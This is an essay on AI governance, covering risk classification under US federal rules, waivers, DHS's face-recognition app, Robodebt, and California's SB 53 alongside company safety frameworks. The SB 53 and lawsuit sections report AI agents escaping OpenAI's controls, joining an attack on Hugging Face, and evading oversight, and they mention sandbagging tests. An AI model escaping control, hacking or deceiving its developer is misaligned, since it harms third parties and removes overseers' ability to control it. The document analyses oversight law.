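The audit offers evidence that low risk labels can result from postponed classification rather than a deliberate response to incentives. In slides on the findings, van Noordt (2024) quotes an organisation that had labelled its simpler systems "minimal" and its advanced text and image tools "limited" before doing any formal classification. It expected to move some of them "when we get round to the actual classification". The organisation wasn't hiding anything, but a provisional label of "minimal" triggers no duties, so nothing forces the organisation to revisit it. If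 the provisional label were "high" until someone had done the assessment, the organisation would have a good reason to complete it.

An executive order of October 2023 gave nine agencies 90 days to assess the risks that AI poses to the infrastructure sectors they oversee, such as water and energy, rather than the risks of their own AI systems. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared all 17 of the resulting assessments with six elements of a sound risk assessment. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges DHS to Update AI Risk Assessment Guidance, Template*, these include a documented method, the identification of AI uses and risks, an evaluation of the level of risk, and mitigation strategies.

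MeriTalk's *GAO DHS Needs to Hone AI Risk Assessment for Critical Infrastructure* reports that every agency submitted its required assessments, but none of the 17 fully covered the six elements. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces part of the problem to Department of Homeland Security guidance, which didn't instruct agencies to fully measure how much harm an attack could cause or how likely it was. Without those two estimates, an agency has little basis for ranking risks.

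The agencies the GAO reviewed had much less reason to play down the risk than the Dutch organisations did. They were describing threats to water plants and power grids, and a high rating wouldn't have taken a tool away from their staff. Their assessments were still incomplete, and short deadlines probably contributed. Better incentives alone would therefore not fix classification, because agencies also need a method that requires them to estimate harm and probability.

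### The EU's self-assessed exemption

The EU's AI Act starts from a list of sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and treats systems for those uses as high-risk. Article 6(3) then provides an exemption. As adopted in 2024, it covers a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also do one of four things:

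- carry out a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market, and authorities can ask to see the documentation. An agency that buys the system may therefore be relying on a classification made by a seller who would prefer the product to carry fewer obligations.

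"Materially influencing" a decision resembles the American "principal basis", but the European text has a firmer limit. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance or behaviour, can never use the exemption. The tool that scored 400 job applicants almost certainly profiles people, so its provider couldn't claim the exemption by arguing that an official was free to ignore the scores. This is a better rule for such cases because anyone who knows what the tool does can apply it without studying how officials behave.

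The rule has hardly any practical effect yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. These systems include AI used in employment, education and law enforcement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Until the duties begin, providers gain little by claiming the exemption, so there is no record yet of how broadly they interpret it.

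### The case for letting agencies classify

The agency staff who run a programme are best placed to know whether a score is a principal basis for a decision, because that depends on who opens the files, how much time they have and what they write down. A central reviewer would mostly read the agency's own description. Central review would also be slow, because one department alone has 90 deployed high-impact uses.

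Classifying too many systems as high risk also causes problems. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, wrote that agencies too often assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. If an agency must prepare a full impact assessment before AI can draft a job advertisement, it may give up on a harmless tool, or do paperwork when it should be testing a dangerous one. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) makes a similar case for handling AI through the existing process for government IT "instead of creating new layers of approvals".

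These are good reasons for agencies to supply the facts and make the first judgement, but weaker reasons for letting the office that wants the tool make the final decision. If that office classifies a system too high, it has to do extra tests and paperwork, whereas classifying it too low harms people like the 360 applicants, who will probably never learn that nobody read their files. M-25-21 partly corrects for this by letting an agency's Chief AI Officer move a system into the high-impact class at any time. But the White House describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", so they aren't neutral either.

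Some of the over-caution may also come from a misunderstanding that agencies could fix without narrowing the high-impact class. Agencies can still use a tool labeled high-impact, as OPM reminds them, but they have to test it, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. For the hiring tool, the agency could keep the right to classify and publish, with its decision, the share of rejected applicants whose files an official had opened. In the example, that share would be at most 30 of 390, or about 8%, and few readers would accept that the score was not a principal basis.

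## Who may approve, waive or stop a government AI system

Once a US agency classifies an AI system as high-impact, someone has to accept the risk of using it, and someone has to switch it off if it doesn't meet the requirements. M-25-21 is much clearer about accepting the risk than about switching the system off.

| Decision | Who makes it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk | An official "at the lowest appropriate level" | Signs the impact assessment after seeing an independent reviewer's comments |
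| Run a pilot without the minimum practices | The Chief AI Officer | Limited scale and duration |
| Waive a practice | The Chief AI Officer, who can't delegate this | A written determination for that system, certified again every year |
| Stop a system that doesn't comply | "The agency" | Must do so safely |

OMB encourages agencies to let the person accountable for a programme's results accept an AI system's risk. That person usually also wants the tool. The independent reviewer works for the same agency but can't have helped develop the system. Much like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the reviewer can only comment.

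OMB makes agencies and their Chief AI Officers jointly responsible for ending non-compliant uses. It explicitly authorizes the officer to waive requirements personally, with only a written justification, so that a tool can keep running. It doesn't explicitly authorize the officer to order another office to stop using a tool, so an officer who wants to shut down a popular one may need the agency head's support.

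### Pilots, waivers and the missing extension

A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if the Chief AI Officer certifies it. People who encounter the system should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices "where practicable". OMB does not limit how many users a pilot can have or how long it can run. Agencies must keep a central record of these certifications but need not publish them, so outsiders see only the word "pilot" in an inventory.

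A waiver is harder to get, because the officer must find that following a practice would either increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground might apply to a tool that spots people in the water, if waiting for the full set of tests would lead to deaths. The second is more open to abuse. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, criticised the same wording in an earlier draft memorandum as too easy to meet. Agencies can be stricter. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

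The officer must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it but doesn't need OMB's approval. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver, along with its justification. If the system is too sensitive to list, the agency must still publish how many uses have a waiver and how many requirements it waived for each. This addresses another of the Brennan Center's complaints, that the public would never learn of some waivers.

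Under the 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced, agencies that were going to miss the deadline could request extensions, as Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy* describes. M-25-21 has no such procedure, so an agency that had not finished the practices for a high-impact system by 3 April 2026 had to stop using it, run it as a genuine pilot or get a waiver.

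### How many waivers agencies reported

Agencies reported very few waivers in 2026, though nobody appears to have published a government-wide total. They reported no extensions, because none were available. In its April survey, FedScoop found that most agencies didn't mention waivers. It called the Department of Energy "one of the only agencies" using one. The department's Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that draws lessons from document searches, but the tool didn't need a waiver because the department had classed it as not high-impact. FedScoop described no waiver for a system that an agency had labelled high-impact.

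The low number doesn't mean agencies had finished the work. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some required information about safeguards. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from the same data, lists 445 high-impact uses, only 16 of which have an established appeal process.

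These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. Many of the blanks in the register belong to pilots and systems not yet in use, which don't have to report safeguards. Agencies also filed most of the data before the April deadline. The entries updated around the deadline are better evidence, and some of those had gaps too. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished and monitoring was still in development. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements either. FedScoop mentions no waiver for either system.

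A likely reason is that granting a waiver is more embarrassing than leaving a gap in the inventory. A senior official who grants a waiver has to attach their name to the decision, defend it in public and recertify it every year. An employee who enters "in progress" in the inventory does none of this, although the system runs without the safeguard in both cases. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach. That could be an improvement if the new waivers replace unexplained gaps.

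The duty to stop had some effect. Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. These agencies probably found it easier to stop tools that few people depended on.

### Homeland Security's face-recognition app

Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street. An officer photographs a face, fingerprints or an identity document. The app sends the image to matching systems at Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and shows the officer possible matches with biographical details. Both agencies are part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

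DHS itself classed ICE's facial recognition app as high-impact. ICE began using it on 20 May 2025, according to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*. In the inventory's January 2026 edition, ICE still marked every safeguard as in progress, including testing, the impact assessment, independent review, operator training, a fail-safe and an appeal process. ICE wrote that it would identify the app's potential impacts during the assessment. By early February, officers had used the app 100,000 times, according to a WIRED report summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

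ICE had not clearly broken M-25-21 at that point. OMB requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys a high-impact system, but it also gave agencies 365 days to put the practices in place. A grace period makes sense for systems that were already running when OMB issued the memorandum. ICE deployed this app almost seven weeks later, yet the deadline still let it operate the app for about ten and a half months without a finished assessment. Limiting the grace period to existing systems would have closed this gap.

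That grace period ended on 3 April. DHS was among the agencies that had not published an updated inventory when FedScoop checked in April, and it didn't publish one until the summer. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that DHS listed the app in that update as still deployed and high-impact, and answered that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". DHS gave no monitoring results and no error rate.

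DHS has not shown that it completed everything by 3 April, though it may have done so and been slow to publish. FedScoop's coverage mentions neither a waiver nor a suspension. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) quotes Anex-Ries as having "pretty big questions" about what happened between April and July.

DHS says in the inventory that the app helps officers confirm identities faster when they have limited information, and that this supports enforcement, investigations and the protection of victims. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) first reported the unfinished safeguards in January. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's questions then or in July.

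ICE also states in its entry that it doesn't own the matching models and did not train, test or evaluate them, because CBP runs them. This creates a difficulty for whoever signs the risk acceptance, because the harm depends both on how often the system returns the wrong person, which CBP can measure, and on what an officer does with a match, which ICE decides. OMB had anticipated part of this problem by requiring an agency without access to a model to test it another way, such as by submitting queries and checking the results. ICE could have done that with photographs of volunteers before any officer used the app.

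In February, the GAO found that the January inventory contained the required information. That finding covered the contents of the filing, not how the systems performed, so safeguards could still be unfinished. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) reached a harsher conclusion, arguing in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE fell short of even the administration's minimal standards of transparency.

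#### Back to "pilot"

DHS's summer update also shows how easily a system can move to an exempt category. ICE had listed a tool that captures and analyses licence plates as operational since September 2025. In the update, it relabelled the tool a pilot without giving a reason and deleted its answers about safeguards, all of which had read "in progress". The change may have been legitimate if ICE had cut the tool back to a small trial and the Chief AI Officer had certified it. Outsiders can't tell, because agencies don't have to publish the certificate.

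ICE retired two other high-impact tools. One was the "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people in immigration proceedings from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The other screened résumés. The duty to stop may have contributed, but agencies also drop tools that don't work, and Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that ICE dropped the Hurricane Score for that reason.

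In October 2026 DHS adopted a new AI directive. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, the directive lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of its requirements, including the ban on prohibited uses. The waiver power in M-25-21 is much narrower and covers only the minimum practices for high-impact AI. The DHS provision can't override laws or OMB's own rules. But the Chief AI Officer alone can now lift a ban that exists only in the directive, so an employee who wants to use a prohibited system can ask that officer for a waiver.

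### Two audits of who was in charge

Veterans Affairs has more high-impact systems than any other agency and met the April deadline on paper. But in January 2026 its inspector general issued a preliminary warning about generative AI in clinical care. The review covered general-purpose chat tools that the department's health service had authorised for use with patient information, including Microsoft's Copilot and an in-house tool called VA GPT. Clinicians can use them to help draft notes or support treatment decisions.

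The inspector general found that the health service had no formal mechanism for identifying, tracking or resolving the risks of these tools. Its AI work relied on informal collaboration between the acting head of the department's AI institute and the Chief AI Officer. The two officials authorised the tools without coordinating with the National Center for Patient Safety, which normally handles hazards to patients.

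The safety office therefore had no role in the approval, and staff on the wards had no route for reporting problems. A doctor who noticed that a chat tool had left a drug allergy out of a summary could correct that summary, but if the tool made the same mistake in forty other hospitals, nobody would learn of it unless someone collected the reports. Having a Chief AI Officer didn't solve this, because the doctor had no procedure for getting a report to that officer. The inspector general published the warning before finishing the review and made no formal recommendations, so the warning came without a corrective plan from management.

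The Australian National Audit Office found a similar weakness at the Australian Taxation Office. Its report *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) rated the tax office's arrangements for overseeing AI and for designing, deploying and monitoring models "partly effective". The tax office had a strategy for automation and AI, but it had not clearly assigned responsibility for AI across the organisation, and its monitoring of models in use was weak. Almost three quarters of the models in production lacked a completed data ethics assessment.

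The tax office agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations, which is a better response than DHS's silence. But agreeing is easy, and only a follow-up audit can show whether practice changed. The figure on ethics assessments is the most worrying finding, because the tax office already had a procedure for them. Models could apparently go into production without a completed assessment, which suggests that nobody with the power to refuse a launch was checking for one.

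### Robodebt

Australian officials had already kept an automated system running despite their doubts about it. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used the system, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported every two weeks. If the figures didn't match and the person couldn't disprove the difference, the government demanded money.

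Averaging fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits. The formula spreads her A$13,000 evenly over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$500 a fortnight while claiming benefits. She owes nothing, but she has to find old payslips to prove it.

The Australian government raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023 and called it "neither fair nor legal". The commission identified a series of occasions when someone could have stopped the scheme.

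| When | Who had reason to doubt the scheme | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, who advised that averaging might not fit the law | The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 said no new legislation was needed |
| Early 2015 | Scott Morrison, the minister, whose briefing mentioned a need for legal change | He took the proposal to cabinet without finding out why that advice had changed |
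| Early 2015 | Kathryn Campbell, head of the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme | The commission found that she knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent |
| From March 2017 | Human Services, after a tribunal member ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt | It didn't appeal, which would have tested the question in public, and kept using the method |
| August 2018 | Social Services, after an outside law firm's draft advice that averaging was unlawful | It left the advice as a draft |
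| September 2019 | The government, after an opinion from its Solicitor-General | It stopped raising debts from averaging alone in November |

Morrison rejected the commission's findings against him. Campbell had described the omission in the cabinet proposal as an oversight, which the commission didn't accept.

Any person or department in the table could have warned about the scheme, and the minister, the department heads or the cabinet could have ended it. The commission's account suggests several reasons why they didn't. The government had already counted the expected savings in its budget, so stopping the scheme would have left a shortfall that someone had to explain. One department was responsible for the law and another for running the scheme, and each could treat the legal question as partly the other's. Lawyers who left advice in draft spared their clients having to act on it. Human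 Services treated the tribunal's rulings as decisions about individual debts, even though the reasoning applied to every averaged debt.

Junior staff objected too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told senior managers in detail how the scheme was producing false debts, but her complaint went to the people responsible for the scheme. Escalating a complaint is of little use if the person who finally decides on it needs the programme to continue.

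Robodebt relied on a fixed formula, so M-25-21 would not have covered it. The commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in general, which would cover schemes like Robodebt.

### What Australia now requires

Australia's main policy, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, still covers AI rather than all automation. Version 2.0 took effect in December 2025 and phases in its requirements. It separates two roles that M-25-21 partly merges. An agency's accountable official is responsible for implementing the policy across the agency and reporting high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency. Each AI use within the policy's scope must also have its own accountable owner. Agencies must keep a register of these uses and assess their impact.

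This would help with the problem at the tax office. If a model has no ethics assessment, an auditor should be able to use the register to find the one owner who has to explain why. The doctor at Veterans Affairs would also have had a named owner to write to.

It would do less about Robodebt, because the scheme's owner would presumably have been an executive in Human Services, and the department's leadership already had reason to doubt the scheme was lawful. Reporting to a central agency doesn't necessarily help either. In its guidance for the policy's first version, the Digital Transformation Agency explained that a report of a high-risk use was not intended to prevent an agency from going ahead, so reporting gave the central agency an overview but no power to veto.

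### Whether one named official becomes a scapegoat

Many officials would object that naming one person mainly gives an agency someone to blame. The American Chief AI Officer, for example, oversees compliance under M-25-21 but only provides "guidance on AI investments" to the agency head and the chief financial officer. An officer who finds that a system needs six months of testing may not be able to pay for the testers, and may have had no say in the contract for the system.

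Procurement can limit the officer's choices before any review begins. The US Department of Agriculture reported that it had too few resources to review the terms of commercial generative AI products and had trouble finding out which underlying models they used. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that agencies and suppliers struggle to tell when during a purchase the risk assessment should happen. If the officer rejects a tool after the agency has signed a contract, the agency pays for something it isn't allowed to use.

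An agency can appoint an AI officer and still lack a working system of control. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports that in early 2025 the DHS inspector general found the department's AI governance inadequate, even though it had named a Chief AI Officer, issued guidance and set up several working groups.

One alternative is to give these decisions to a board that controls funding. At the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and property for the government, a board chaired by the deputy administrator oversees AI and funds the agency's data priorities, according to GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan*. Such a board can pay for the missing tests, but it may meet too rarely to quickly stop a system that is misidentifying people. Like any committee, it also spreads responsibility among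 its members.

The objection holds for responsibility for fixing a system, which takes money, staff and cooperation from suppliers, but it is much weaker against a right to stop one. An official doesn't need a budget to suspend an app, although other people will bear the consequences and will press for a reversal. Robodebt is also a reason not to assume that whoever controls the budget should hold this right, because the leaders who controlled that scheme had the most to lose from ending it.

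A sensible division of authority would let the Chief AI Officer suspend any high-impact system that lacks a required safeguard, and make the agency head responsible for funding the repair. The agency head could overrule the suspension, but only in a signed and published decision, as with a waiver. Publication would protect the officer from being made a scapegoat for a later failure, because investigators could see who turned the system back on.

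## What changes when a company's own policy becomes a legal duty

In California, a large AI developer that ignores its own safety framework now breaks the law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The company still writes the rules, but the Act adds a fine and a public official who can sue over a breach, both of which voluntary policies lack.

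### How SB 53 works

The full duties apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must produce four kinds of document.

| Document | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risks | The public | Within 30 days of a material change, with a justification |
| Transparency report on a new model | The public | At release |
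| Summary of risk assessments for internal use of models | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| Report of a "critical safety incident" | The same office, in confidence | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

A company that breaks its own framework, fails to make a required report or publishes a misleading statement about its risks faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains.

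On the three scales introduced at the start, SB 53 greatly raises obligation and also raises delegation, because a court can now rule on a breach, but it adds little precision. Companies must explain whether and how they manage risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but according to an analysis by the California Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. If a company writes "we apply appropriate safeguards," that statement becomes a legal duty but is about as hard to enforce as it was before.

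Lawmakers also weakened the bill before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and moved risk assessments for internally used models out of public view, according to a list of amendments published by the California Legislature. An earlier version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required independent audits from 2030.

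The argument for such a light law is that nobody yet knows what a good rule would be. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that companies hold most of the expertise, so the state should let them design their own practices, require them to disclose the evidence, and give government bodies the power to verify it. Better rules can follow once the evidence exists. This works only if the important evidence reaches the state, and the law's first big test went badly on that point.

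### Why the Hugging Face breach was not reportable

About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

The official's answer follows from the definition of a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model or having its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stolen counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the harm from a break-in at one company is far below the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

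That last category might have applied. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, and the company had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But someone would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the breach was reportable under California's law or the similar ones in New York and Illinois.

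The amendment that limited some types of incident to those causing actual harm excluded near misses, the events a state would most want to learn from before anyone gets hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have adopted his earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

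OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. The proposal would require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger security requirements (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that can't absorb the cost, but added that the protections may be needed anyway. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would address much of his objection if California also applied it to the new duties.

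### New York, the EU and Washington

New York's RAISE Act copies much of California's approach. The version legislators first passed also banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments dropped the ban. The European Union went further on what company policies should contain. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory.

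| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Code of Practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required content | How the company handles catastrophic risk, without minimum standards | Similar to California's | Measurable risk tiers, safety margins, named responsibilities and a report on each model |
| Who receives documents | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where needed |
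| Deadline for incidents | 15 days or 24 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

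The EU's maximum penalty is much larger than California's. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was nearing $20 billion a year in early 2026. For a company of that size, the EU's maximum would be $600 million, 600 times the maximum for a single penalty in California. The Commission can also demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model and, in serious cases, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

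EU officials can also read commitments that a Californian prosecutor may never have seen. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's legal framework in California, but in the EU it is only the public summary of a longer document. The Code expects risk tiers for four named risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI's published text describes no tiers for harmful manipulation, but the longer document may.

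Congress could still override (preempt) the state laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that it do so, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, two members of Congress, one from each party, released a draft bill in June, and OpenAI published a blueprint for what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn the state laws into a national one. The White House and OpenAI plans would both replace state rules with federal ones, but with nearly opposite effects on binding force. By mid-November Congress had not passed a comprehensive bill, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force.

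SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent, according to the text published by the California Legislature.

### One company, two frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI each had a detailed safety framework before SB 53, but neither company now uses that framework to meet its legal duty. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary document. OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and kept the *Preparedness Framework* alongside it.

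Gallagher objects that the detailed commitments are now voluntary while the legally binding ones are vague. One direct test is to compare how OpenAI's two texts apply to a model that reaches the top tier for cyberattacks in both.

| Question | *Preparedness Framework* (voluntary) | *Frontier Governance Framework* (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Must development stop? | Yes, until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard | No rule for this tier |
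| Which safeguards does the model need? | Ones that meet the Critical standard | "Appropriate" ones, tailored to the model and its deployment |
| When may OpenAI release it? | When safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | When the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels" |
| When may staff use it? | After safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale use; this applies from the tier below | When the remaining risk is acceptable |
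| Who decides? | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | No name; it refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* |

The legal document strongly supports the criticism. It ranks models by danger but attaches no particular safeguard to any rank. Its firmest commitment is that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. This is close to the hypothetical promise that left the launch manager stuck.

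The Midas Project based its February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The requirement at issue does not appear in the legal document that OpenAI published three months later, so if the same dispute arose today, OpenAI could argue that it had at worst departed from a voluntary policy.

The attorney general could still argue that at least part of the *Preparedness Framework* is binding. OpenAI states in the legal document that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it relies on the older one to explain who approves a launch. The argument is not strong for the safeguards, because OpenAI also names the newer document alone as its framework under SB 53. No court has ruled on the point.

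Anthropic's legal compliance framework covers more risks than its voluntary policy but requires less about each, so it only partly fits the usual pattern of a detailed voluntary document and a thin legal one. Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks, four kinds of weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and has a tiered system for evaluating models. It therefore includes cyber, nuclear and radiological risks that the February 2026 rewrite dropped from the voluntary policy. But according to Gallagher, the framework defines tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them.

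#### The companies' reasons

Anthropic explains that its voluntary policy should reflect what it believes is best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". OpenAI gives a similar reason and adds that the *Preparedness Framework* uses its own definition of catastrophic harm and doesn't depend on the legal thresholds for computing power, so OpenAI can apply it to models that the laws don't cover.

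A better argument for having two documents, which neither company makes so plainly, is that they let engineers keep writing down goals they may miss. If every sentence in an ambitious policy could lead to a lawsuit, the company's lawyers would delete the ambitious ones. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, makes a related defense of SB 53's lack of prescription, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to set the right standards.

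I would expect this effect to be real, but it justifies a voluntary document, not an empty legal one.

OpenAI could include in the legal text a few duties it is certain to meet, such as publishing a model's tier on the day of release.

When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework, it also wrote that the law ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it openly dropped its promise to pause. SB 53 requires a company to follow its current framework, but lets the company change it if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped the promise even if it had been in the compliance framework.

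### The September complaint about missing tiers

Forlini and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The group alleged that OpenAI's legal framework describes risk tiers, but that the company assigned none to its next three major releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. In the system cards, OpenAI instead rated the models under its *Preparedness Framework*, which has no rating for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face breach had just made prominent.

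Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, stressed how little the law requires. Companies choose their own rules, he told Fortune, and "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said it invests heavily in evaluating risks and publishes its findings through system cards and frameworks. It also repeated its earlier account of how the two frameworks fit together, which doesn't explain why the tiers were missing.

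Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what it promised, and the framework never states outright that it will publish a tier for every model. It commits OpenAI to three relevant things:

- estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable"
- reviewing the tiers for each category of risk when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk
- documenting the results in a model report, and publishing details in system cards "or in other reporting"

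SB 53 also requires the transparency report for a new model to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments the company made under its framework.

The complaint is weakest on cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI published ratings for both under the older framework, from which a reader can work out the missing tiers. There were no tiers to assign for manipulation. The Midas Project has a good case on loss of control. If OpenAI reviewed Astra against the loss-of-control tiers, it owed the public a summary of the result. If it didn't, it seems to have skipped a step in its own framework. OpenAI's best defence is that the Astra card reported tests of sandbagging and evading monitors, which might count as a summary even without a tier. A court could accept that, but readers would still have to guess what OpenAI concluded.

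The stakes are smaller than the headlines suggest. Forlini and Nolan write that OpenAI has committed to different safeguards for each tier, but the framework does not list safeguards by tier. Publishing "Tier 2" for Astra would have informed outsiders without obliging OpenAI to do anything further. The penalty would also be small relative to OpenAI's valuation, which Gallagher puts at $730 billion. Three violations would cost at most $3 million, and even if a court counted each of the four risk categories separately for each model, the maximum would be $12 million.

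No penalty under SB 53 has become public, for this complaint or any other.

### Safety promises as claims to consumers

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, mainly under laws much older than SB 53. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over breaches of other laws.

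The suit alleges that OpenAI's public assurances misled customers. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, but it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little beyond public information. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

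These are allegations, and one already conflicts with OpenAI's account. The complaint alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's technical report, its own investigators discovered it. Unlike SB 53's reports, a lawsuit lets each side demand the other's records and has a judge decide which account is right.

This route also avoids SB 53's cap. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may count violations by the number of people a company misled. At $2,500 each, 400 violations would match SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. The state is also asking for an order that would make OpenAI change how it tests models. Florida had sued in June on similar grounds, alleging that OpenAI was "falsely assuring users it was safe", according to the Florida Attorney General's Office.

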